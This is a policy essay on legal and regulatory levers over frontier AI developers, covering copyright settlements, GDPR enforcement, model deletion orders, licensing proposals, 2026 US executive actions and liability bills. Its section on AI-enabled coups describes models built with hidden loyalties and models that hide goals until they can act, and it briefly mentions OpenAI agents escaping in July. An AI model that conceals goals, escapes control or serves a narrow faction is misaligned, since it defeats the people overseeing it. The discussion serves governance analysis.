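Technology companies' products rely on data from the public, which gives people influence over the companies. Nicholas Vincent and colleagues introduced the term "data leverage" for this influence in *Data Leverage* (2020). People can use it by deleting or withholding their data (a data strike), supplying misleading data (data poisoning), or giving data to a competitor they prefer (conscious data contribution).

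Vincent and colleagues wanted to give the public more power, but the effects of their tactics on safety are less clear. Data poisoning might make a model fail in ways its developer can't predict. Conscious data contribution might strengthen a smaller company enough for it to join the race.

A data strike is the most likely of these to slow a developer down, but it would have to be enormous. Someone who has written a million words online has produced about 1.3 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the 15 trillion used to train Switzerland's Apertus model. Even a million such people could withhold only about 9% of that amount, and they couldn't take back what companies had already copied. A large publisher has more leverage, especially if it can go to court.

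### What Anthropic paid for

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on its market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions of others from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a general-purpose library out of pirated copies was not (Contreras, 2026). According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), the practical result is that companies may train on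 books they have bought legally.

Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated books. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the usual minimum of $750. Books qualify only if their owners registered them with the Copyright Office in time. The owners gave up their claims over past training, but they can still sue over what Claude writes and anything Anthropic has done since August 25, 2025.

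Settlement payments may take a while to arrive. Several appeals followed the July approval, mostly over lawyers' fees, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). About 100 authors and publishers who had opted out also filed their own lawsuits.

Anthropic had good reason to settle. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, which would have come to $72 billion for the books on the list. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025. Even a small chance of losing that much could make a company more careful, but the risk came from how Anthropic had obtained the books, not from training on them, which Alsup had already approved.

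### How strong is the brake?

Anthropic was worth $965 billion by June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Its $1.5 billion settlement equals about 0.16% of that value, 18 days of revenue at $30 billion a year, and about five weeks of rent on xAI's data centers. Anthropic is paying in installments, with the last $450 million due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

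The settlement looks larger when compared with the cost of a training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, so Anthropic could have paid for ten such runs with the same money. But the final run is only part of the cost of a new model.

The bigger weakness is that Anthropic owes the money for past conduct, so canceling the next version of Claude wouldn't reduce what it owes. If other courts follow Alsup, Anthropic can train future models on books it buys. At $30 each, one copy of every book in the settlement would cost about $14.5 million, around 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay. The case gave AI companies a strong reason to stop using pirate sites, but little reason to train fewer models.

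### What other courts have decided

By late March 2026, copyright owners had filed 97 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, according to the *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows these cases. The table lists the most important American and European rulings.

| Case | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
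| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal trial court, California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | The same court, June 2025 | Training without permission is usually not fair use, but these authors had not presented the evidence to win |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Federal appeals court, Philadelphia, September 2026 | Copying legal summaries to build a competing search tool was not fair use |
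| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | High Court, London, November 2025 | A model that does not store copies of images is not itself an infringing copy |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Regional court, Munich, November 2025 | Song lyrics that a model can reproduce are contained in the model |
| *Kneschke v. LAION* | Appeals court, Hamburg, December 2025 | A nonprofit could copy a photograph to build a dataset |

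The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes a growing consensus among American judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. The judge in *Kadrey* agreed, but worried that AI could flood the market with competing books. If other judges accept this "market dilution" argument, even a company that bought every book it used might need permission to train on them. Such a rule would affect future models much more than the *Bartz* settlement does.

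*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) was the first ruling on AI training from a federal appeals court. Ross Intelligence hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos using summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross's software answered lawyers' questions with passages from the decisions, not the summaries. Judge Montgomery-Reeves treated this as an ordinary copyright case because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but the summaries were quicker to use. The court rejected that justification, writing that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

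Ross's system did not generate new text, so the decision doesn't settle the cases against chatbots. Copyright lawyers still expect an early test of its reasoning in those cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A newspaper could argue that people ask ChatGPT about the news instead of reading its articles, and OpenAI could answer that they also use ChatGPT for thousands of other things.

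*The New York Times* and other publishers are making a much larger claim against OpenAI, over 10.8 million works. They were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If the publishers won and the court counted every work separately, damages would be $8.1 billion at the usual minimum of $750 per work, or about $32 billion at the $3,000 per work that Anthropic paid. Damages that large could affect OpenAI's plans, but the US Justice Department has sided with the company. It told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

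The court could also rule differently on training than on what a chatbot later does. Rijo describes a filing in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. A ruling like that would make some products more expensive without restricting training.

Music publishers have had mixed results in court against Anthropic. In October, a judge seemed open to the argument that training Claude on lyrics was fair use, but at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*). In another suit, the publishers are seeking $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed those claims in November but let the publishers try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement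 Claims, For Now*).

In the EU, by contrast, a 2019 directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. Research organizations can do so for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. Publishers can use the opt-out to refuse or to demand payment, provided that developers respect it. In the Munich case, OpenAI could not rely on this exception for lyrics that its models had memorized. Copyright claims can also depend on where a model was trained. In *Getty*, Getty dropped its claim over training because it couldn't show that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain, and a developer can choose to train its models in a country with weaker rules.

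Lawsuits have not visibly slowed the leading companies. In the three years since the *Times* sued, OpenAI has gone from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. It might have moved faster without the lawsuits, but they can't have slowed it much.

### Personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data only if it has a legal basis. Developers can't realistically get consent from everyone mentioned on billions of web pages, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, they have to show that their purpose is lawful, that they need the data for it, and that people's rights don't outweigh that purpose.

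People can object to the use of their data in training and, in some circumstances, have it erased. Erasing it from a dataset is fairly easy, but a trained model has no separate record of a person to delete, because what it learned is spread across billions of parameters. The developer can block certain answers or leave the person's data out of the next training run. Retraining after every request would slow development considerably, but regulators haven't demanded it.

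The largest GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company that earns $30 billion a year. Enforcement against developers of large models has been much milder:

- **OpenAI.** In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. It restored the service after adding clearer notices and a form for objecting to training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome later annulled the fine.
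- **X.** Ireland's regulator went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over about three months.
- **Meta.** At the Irish regulator's request, Meta postponed training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. It went ahead in May 2025 after offering an opt-out, and a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it.

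Meta's case is the best evidence that data protection can cause a delay, since the company waited almost a year. But the delay affected only one source of data, and Meta trained and released several new Llama models in the meantime.

These cases gave people some control they would not otherwise have had. They also show that a regulator can keep a product out of a country, at least for a while. Blocking products may become harder, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest.

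### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can sometimes order a company to delete a model as well as the data used to build it. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. The next year, it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete any models it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission.

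Having to delete a model can hurt a developer far more than a fine. Suppose a model brings in $500 million a month and would take four months to replace. Deleting it would cost the developer $2 billion in revenue, more than a hundred times the fine that Italy tried to impose on OpenAI. A developer that is only fined can treat the fine as a business expense and keep earning money from the model.

European regulators have a similar power. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised in December 2024 that they could order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model if milder measures were not enough. The *Times* also asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed when it sued in 2023. But no court or regulator appears to have made a frontier developer delete one of its leading models. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files,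 but not the models it had trained.

If a regulator ordered a developer to delete a model, the developer could train a replacement without the disputed data, and the new model might be just as dangerous. It might be less safe if the developer rushed its tests to get the product back on sale. If the deleted model was open-weight, the order would not remove copies that other people had already downloaded.

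### What the Hollywood unions won

American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under their new contract, AI output didn't count as literary material, so a studio couldn't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also couldn't force writers to use AI, and had to tell them if material they received was AI-generated. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike and won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of its members. In 2025, it won similar protections for video game performers, who can suspend their consent to new AI-generated performances during a strike.

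These contracts gave workers real power over how studios use AI but did little to restrict training. The writers had asked for a ban on using their scripts to train AI, but they got only a clause preserving their union's right to argue that such training was illegal. The contracts also bound only the studios, not developers such as OpenAI. Studios are too small a part of the market for any drop in their AI purchases to change how fast a frontier developer moves.

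Claims by data workers relate more directly to the training process. In California, people who rated and corrected AI answers have sued Scale AI and Surge AI, saying the companies wrongly treated them as independent contractors. If these and other data workers won higher pay, human feedback would become more expensive. Higher pay would be worthwhile for the workers' sake, but developers might respond by using AI to do more of the rating, with fewer people checking the results.

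### Who can afford a license?

According to Brinsa, Ross blamed the cost of the lawsuit when it shut down its service in 2021, five years before it lost its appeal. Anthropic settled its copyright case for far more than Ross could have paid, and continued to grow. A general duty to license training data would probably also hurt small companies more than large ones. If licensing a good collection cost $300 million a year, that would equal 1% of Anthropic's revenue but ten times the revenue of a start-up that earns $30 million.

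If the price were instead a royalty of 1% of revenue, Anthropic would still pay $300 million, but the start-up would pay only $300,000. Lawmakers could set such a royalty and let any developer pay it. In private negotiations, though, a publisher may prefer one large payment from Google to a hundred small ones.

Licensing can also turn opponents into business partners. Warner Music settled its lawsuits against the AI music companies Suno and Udio and planned music platforms with them, PYMNTS reports, citing Reuters. Once a record company earns money from an AI product, it has less reason to want the product delayed.

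Not all the money goes to creators. Under Anthropic's settlement, publishers generally take half of the payment for a book if their contract with the author is still in force. Writer Beware calculates that Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the settlement list, could receive about $21 million. Copyright therefore moves some power from AI companies to authors and some to other large companies. EFF, a digital rights group, opposes any use of copyright to restrict training because it thinks the right to learn from existing works is essential to free expression.

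In most of the racing models, more competitors make a race more dangerous. If they are right, licensing costs might reduce catastrophic risk by keeping newcomers out. But that would protect the leading companies, which would still be racing one another.

### The dangerous material may be free

Copyright, data protection and labor claims will probably slow frontier AI less as developers find other sources of data. Developers can train a model on text generated by another model, although that text still draws partly on the work of human authors. They can also give a model programming or mathematics problems and reward it when a computer confirms the answer. This training needs very little text from novelists or newspapers, and it can improve skills that an AI agent uses for hacking.

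The amount of protected material a model was trained on is also a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. A model trained on properly licensed virology papers might infringe no copyrights and still be much more helpful to someone making a weapon than a model trained on a million pirated romance novels. Many scientific papers are free for anyone to copy, so even a strict copyright law wouldn't keep them out of a training set.

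Restricting training data can make a model safer if the restriction covers the right data. EleutherAI's biology filter, for example, selected documents by what a model could learn from them, regardless of who owned them. A law with the same purpose would also have to select data this way, and it could leave authors' claims for payment to copyright law.

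## Is AI easier to oversee when fewer organizations build it?

Filtering dangerous material out of training data protects the public only if every developer that could build a dangerous model does it. A government therefore has to know who those developers are and check each of them, which is easier with three developers than with thirty. Some people would go further and allow only one project, run by one or more governments, to build the most powerful AI.

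### Proposals for a single project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The commission mainly wanted the US to develop AGI before China did. The program would have paid private companies through long-term contracts, so it would not strictly have been a single project.

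In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a multinational consortium that would put safety first and be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether governments should build AGI together and what the best feasible version of such a project would look like.

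### What merging the labs would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the case for merging the leading Western labs. The clearest benefit is less racing, since no Western rival could overtake the project while it ran more tests. This is consistent with most of the racing models. But teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. A merger would also end useful rivalry in which companies look for flaws in one another's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

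The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could later use to pause development. But China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Stopping a project founded to beat China would also be politically difficult.

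Security raises a similar problem. Suppose each of five projects has a 5% chance a year of having its model weights stolen. The chance that at least one of them does is about 23%. A single project with the same security would have a 5% chance, and the government would probably protect it better. But spies would concentrate on it, and if their extra effort raised the chance above 23%, merging the five projects would make theft more likely.

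Fewer projects would make inspection easier. A government with 60 inspectors could station 20 at each of three developers, but only two at each of 30. Inspectors could verify a pause more easily at a few sites they already knew. They would still have to find any site that a developer had hidden, which gets harder as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a training run that needs 36,000 chips today will need 1,000 in two years.

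Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western AI project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. It puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledges that a higher risk could outweigh its concern about power.

### The Baruch Plan

American officials faced a similar inspection problem after the Second World War. A 1946 report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear programs, because a country could hide weapons work inside a legitimate one. It recommended that an international authority control uranium mining and the plants that made bomb material. If nobody else could lawfully run such a plant, inspectors could establish a violation just by finding one, without having to work out what it was for.

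The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its own territory. A single organization would still have controlled all the plants.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. His version added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

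The inspection argument applies only partly to AI. A plant that makes bomb material is distinctive, but a data center training a dangerous model can look much like one running chatbots, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. The political obstacle is more familiar, because the country leading in AI would be asking others to stop before it gave up its own lead.

### How a small group could seize power

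A coup normally needs many people, because soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running. They can block a coup by refusing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI far more capable than 2025 systems could remove this obstacle.

A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only the president. A lab's chief executive could have its AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into its next models, and those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors until one of them was running military robots. A few insiders could also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into an army's systems.

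A single AI project could more easily hide loyalties in its models and keep the best models to itself. When there are several projects, experts at one lab can examine another lab's models and may notice a hidden loyalty. Competition also pushes each lab to sell its best models, which gives other people similar abilities. A law could require a single project to share its models with private companies, but Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project had become very powerful.

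Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralization unless they need it to reduce other risks, to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to make sure nobody can command enough of it to stage a coup. The danger of such a coup is still hypothetical, since it depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as military planning. But researchers have built experimental models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them.

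Spreading powerful AI widely could also help people who want to overthrow a government. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos models, argues that once competitors' models and open models can hack as well as Mythos, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a country at a critical moment. Having several closely supervised developers therefore seems safer than a monopoly or unrestricted release.

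### Amodei's aviation model

Licensing lets a government supervise several developers without merging them. The government decides who may train or release a powerful model, but private companies still build it. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a version of this based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

His proposal would require a qualified third party to test any model above a compute threshold. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. It could use this power only for those four risks, with safeguards against political favoritism.

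Amodei previously favored transparency laws because nobody yet knew which rules would work. He now considers the dangers clear enough to justify binding rules, and says stricter ones may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. But requiring permission to release a model does little to address accidents before release, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. The proposal would address such accidents mainly through security standards and incident reports.

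Aviation also shows how a regulator can come to depend on a company. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so the FAA cannot treat it as one applicant among many. The FAA also lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a House committee later blamed the FAA's weak oversight as well as Boeing. After the second crash, China and many other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did, whereas a single global regulator might have kept it flying everywhere.

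A government that relied on one AI project would have even less freedom to stop it, because doing so might mean switching off systems its own army and hospitals used. The United States has so far avoided relying on a single project. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If safety officials suspended one company's model, the military could turn to another.

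### Does a license protect the companies that hold one?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, calls Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers. He predicts long queues for approval and accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, with exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's abilities (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026).

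*Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the capture argument in more detail. It says that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up couldn't keep up with complicated rules. It compares the plan to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics.

Whether this is right depends on which training runs the rule covers. Suppose a test costs $5 million. That is a sixth of annual revenue for a start-up earning $30 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. But if the rule covered only training runs of at least 10²⁶ operations, the start-up would already have to spend about $140 million on computing, and the test would add less than 4% to that. A ten-person company that couldn't afford such a run would never need a license.

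A high compute threshold could still favor Anthropic. According to Kaplan, its chief science officer, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A testing requirement with a threshold at that level would exempt those models, but a less efficient competitor might have to test a weaker one. To avoid this, the threshold would also have to depend on a model's abilities.

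| Feature | Version that protects large companies | Version that restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Covers small developers, or misses powerful models that took little compute | Covers the most capable models, however their developers trained them |
| Fees | The same for everyone | Rise with revenue |
| Testers | The developer chooses and pays them | A public body assigns them and pays them from a common fund |
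| Appeals | Only a company with expensive lawyers can realistically use them | A quick, cheap review for developers, and a way for outsiders to challenge an approval |

Deadlines for approval decisions matter too. A start-up with $30 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month would use up half its money during a three-month wait. Anthropic might lose more revenue while it waited, but it would survive. A deadline would protect the start-up, as long as a late decision didn't mean automatic approval for a dangerous model.

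The critics have a stronger case on open-weight models. A tester would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, so an open model could fail a test that an equally capable closed model would pass. This would help Anthropic, which keeps its best models closed. The different results would also reflect a real difference in risk, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. A rule could therefore reduce the danger and also strengthen the largest companies, even if nobody designed it to help them.

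### What Washington did in 2026

The US government created something close to licensing without passing a law. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, describes a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the system covers. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps them choose. An earlier version set the period at 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

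The order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the administration used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The models became available again on July 1.

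OpenAI followed on June 26, confirming that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. It said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress. Export controls do rest on a statute, but that statute covers foreign access rather than safety testing. The system is seriously flawed as a license because the test is classified, the framework is secret, and the order gives companies no right they could enforce in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", but agrees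 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

Without published standards, outsiders can't tell whether officials issued the order because Fable 5 frightened them or because they wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had already been in a dispute with the Department of War, and Stead and Hobbs call that dispute a warning shot about concentrated power.

The episode showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market, which is a far stronger check on a company than SB 53's $1 million fine. But early access begins shortly before release, so it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face a month later.

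By September, the White House was asking companies to police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the accord of September 29. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and independent board members make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal requirements. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", without changing the rules.

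Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", Basu reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. It also reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that OpenAI received any favor, but when officials decide case by case, every company has a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

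### When the state holds the power

Officials who can hold back a model can ask for something in return for its release. The James Madison Institute warns that a government could first request reasonable safety measures and later demand changes to what a model is allowed to say. The company would lose power, but voters and courts would gain little if the bargaining took place in private.

The June order also gives the NSA two roles that may conflict. The agency spies on foreign governments, partly by hacking, so it could benefit from the abilities it is supposed to assess. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during early access, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't check those limits. Choosing the trusted partners also gives power, because a security company that gets a model a month early has an advantage over its competitors.

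Other countries have even less say. If American officials withdrew Claude from a British hospital that depends on it, British voters couldn't remove those officials from office. Kahn cites a report that Britain began studying how much it would lose without access to American models, partly because of the restriction on Fable 5.

Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. These rules would not stop an engineered pandemic, but they would address the danger that a president could use safety powers to take permanent control. Such a takeover would also be a catastrophe, so a licensing law that made one more likely could fail at both aims.

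### Governments as shareholders

A government can also gain influence by buying shares. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalization usually starts with subsidies, government contracts, export controls and small stakes rather than a seizure, and that it has already begun in AI. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer that has received public support.

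A government stake in an AI company would let the public share in the profits, but it could also give the company political protection. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, and a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $7 billion.

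The US Atomic Energy Commission had such a conflict from 1954, when it became responsible for both promoting and regulating civil nuclear power. Critics argued that it neglected safety to help the industry grow, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate agency.

Kalash would separate the state's role as shareholder from its roles as regulator and customer by putting any shares in a public fund with little or no voting power, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The companies would get no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law, and no promise of a bailout. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because a president who appoints both the fund's managers and the safety regulator could still pressure either.

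## How do these measures help or undermine one another?

A government that owns shares in an AI company may hesitate to enforce safety rules against it. A disclosure law can make a lawsuit easier to win, but the threat of lawsuits can make a company disclose less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* presents its principles as a package rather than as alternatives. But legislators often offer companies relief from one measure in exchange for accepting another.

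### Measures that reinforce each other

In a negligence case, the court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and it can compare the defendant's conduct with published safety frameworks. If four of the five leading developers test hacking agents without internet access, the fifth would struggle to argue that the precaution was unusual. A court can even require a precaution that most of an industry neglects. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most owners did not supply radios.

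Frameworks matter less under strict liability, where the main dispute would be whether the company's model caused the injury. Incident reports and records of what the model did would help the victim more than frameworks would.

Whistleblowers can reveal false disclosures. Anyone can see whether a company published a test result, but usually only its staff know whether it reran the test until it got the result it wanted. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, and California protects employees who report violations of law, so an employee who reports such a statement is protected. Federal bills don't always combine disclosure rules with whistleblower protection in this way. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on risk frameworks and audits,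 gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The sponsors' June draft had included protection against retaliation.

Liability makes insurance attractive, and insurers have a reason to demand audits. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover and an insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 2% a year, so a fair premium is $20 million. If a $3 million audit convinced the insurer that the chance was only 1%, the premium would fall by $10 million. Lying to the insurer would also be risky, because an insurer can often cancel a policy if the customer hid an important fact when applying. But liability policies commonly forbid customers to admit fault without the insurer's consent, which could delay an honest account of an accident.

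### Why a company might prefer not to know

Fear of lawsuits can stop a company from recording what it knows. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. In a 2008 presentation, GM had advised staff to avoid 69 words and phrases, including "defect" and "dangerous".

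AI developers have a similar motive, since OpenAI has warned about cyberattacks and California is already using those warnings against the company. The strength of this motive depends on the liability rule. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. A $10 million test would find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $200 million. Left unrepaired, the flaw would have a 50% chance of causing $1 billion of harm.

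Under strict liability, skipping the test would cost the developer an expected $100 million in damages. Running it would cost $50 million on average, including the 20% chance of paying for the repair, so the developer would run it.

Suppose negligence rules apply and no accepted standard requires the test, so a court would blame the developer for skipping it only 10% of the time. The court would certainly blame the developer, however, for ignoring a flaw it had found. Skipping the test would then cost an expected $10 million, while running it would still cost $50 million, so the developer would be better off not knowing about any flaw. A law requiring the test could make testing the cheaper choice if it raised the chance of blame for skipping it above 50%.

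Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for flaws, but not necessarily to tell anyone about them. The company's records could help a victim prove that the model caused her injury. If courts adopted the punitive damages Weil proposes, evidence that the company had seen a larger danger could also increase the award.

Aviation law deals with this by separating the investigation of a crash from the lawsuits over it. Victims can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause in a suit for damages, but they can use the underlying facts. AI law could protect an auditor's analysis in the same way. It should not protect the test results, or a company could hide damaging evidence by handing it to an auditor.

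Candor may also cost less than lawyers fear. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. An AI company facing a billion-dollar claim might be less willing to apologize than a hospital.

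### When compliance becomes a defense

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. A developer that followed a vague framework could still tell a jury that it had done everything California required. Legislators can prevent this argument by stating that compliance is no defense, or they can instead grant immunity to developers that comply.

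Complete immunity would remove much of a developer's reason to do more than the law requires, because extra safeguards would no longer reduce the damages it might have to pay.

The table shows what developers would gain and accept under five proposals.

| Proposal | What developers would gain | What they would accept | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Immunity for some errors when professionals use their systems | Publishing technical documents and keeping them current | Introduced in June 2025, with no reported progress |
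| California's SB 813, original version | A defense against claims for injury and property damage | Certification by a private body that the state approves | Did not pass in 2025; no such defense appears to be in force |
| Blackburn draft | Relief from some conflicting state laws | New lawsuits, federal tests and audits | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Protection from new state rules on catastrophic risk transparency | Federal audits, reports and possible suspension of a model | Introduced in July; its sponsors are revising it |
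| Senate draft | An override of state AI laws | A duty to prevent catastrophes, and possible bans on release | Talks stalled in September; no published text |

### Immunity for documents or a certificate

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would make AI developers immune from certain civil claims if they meet safe harbor conditions, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The immunity would cover errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the model's test results, limitations and instructions for how it should behave. The developer would remain liable for recklessness and fraud.

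A patient could no longer sue the developer but could still sue her doctor. The doctor would get better information about the system, but would also bear the cost of flaws that only the developer could fix. The immunity would weaken the courts' check on AI companies. Leading developers already publish much of this information, so the public would give them immunity partly for things they do anyway.

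The RISE Act would have little effect on catastrophic risk. It wouldn't protect a developer from liability if its agents hacked another company, because no professional would have been using them to serve a client. It also wouldn't require the developer to make a dangerous model safer. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, and its sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, did not run for reelection.

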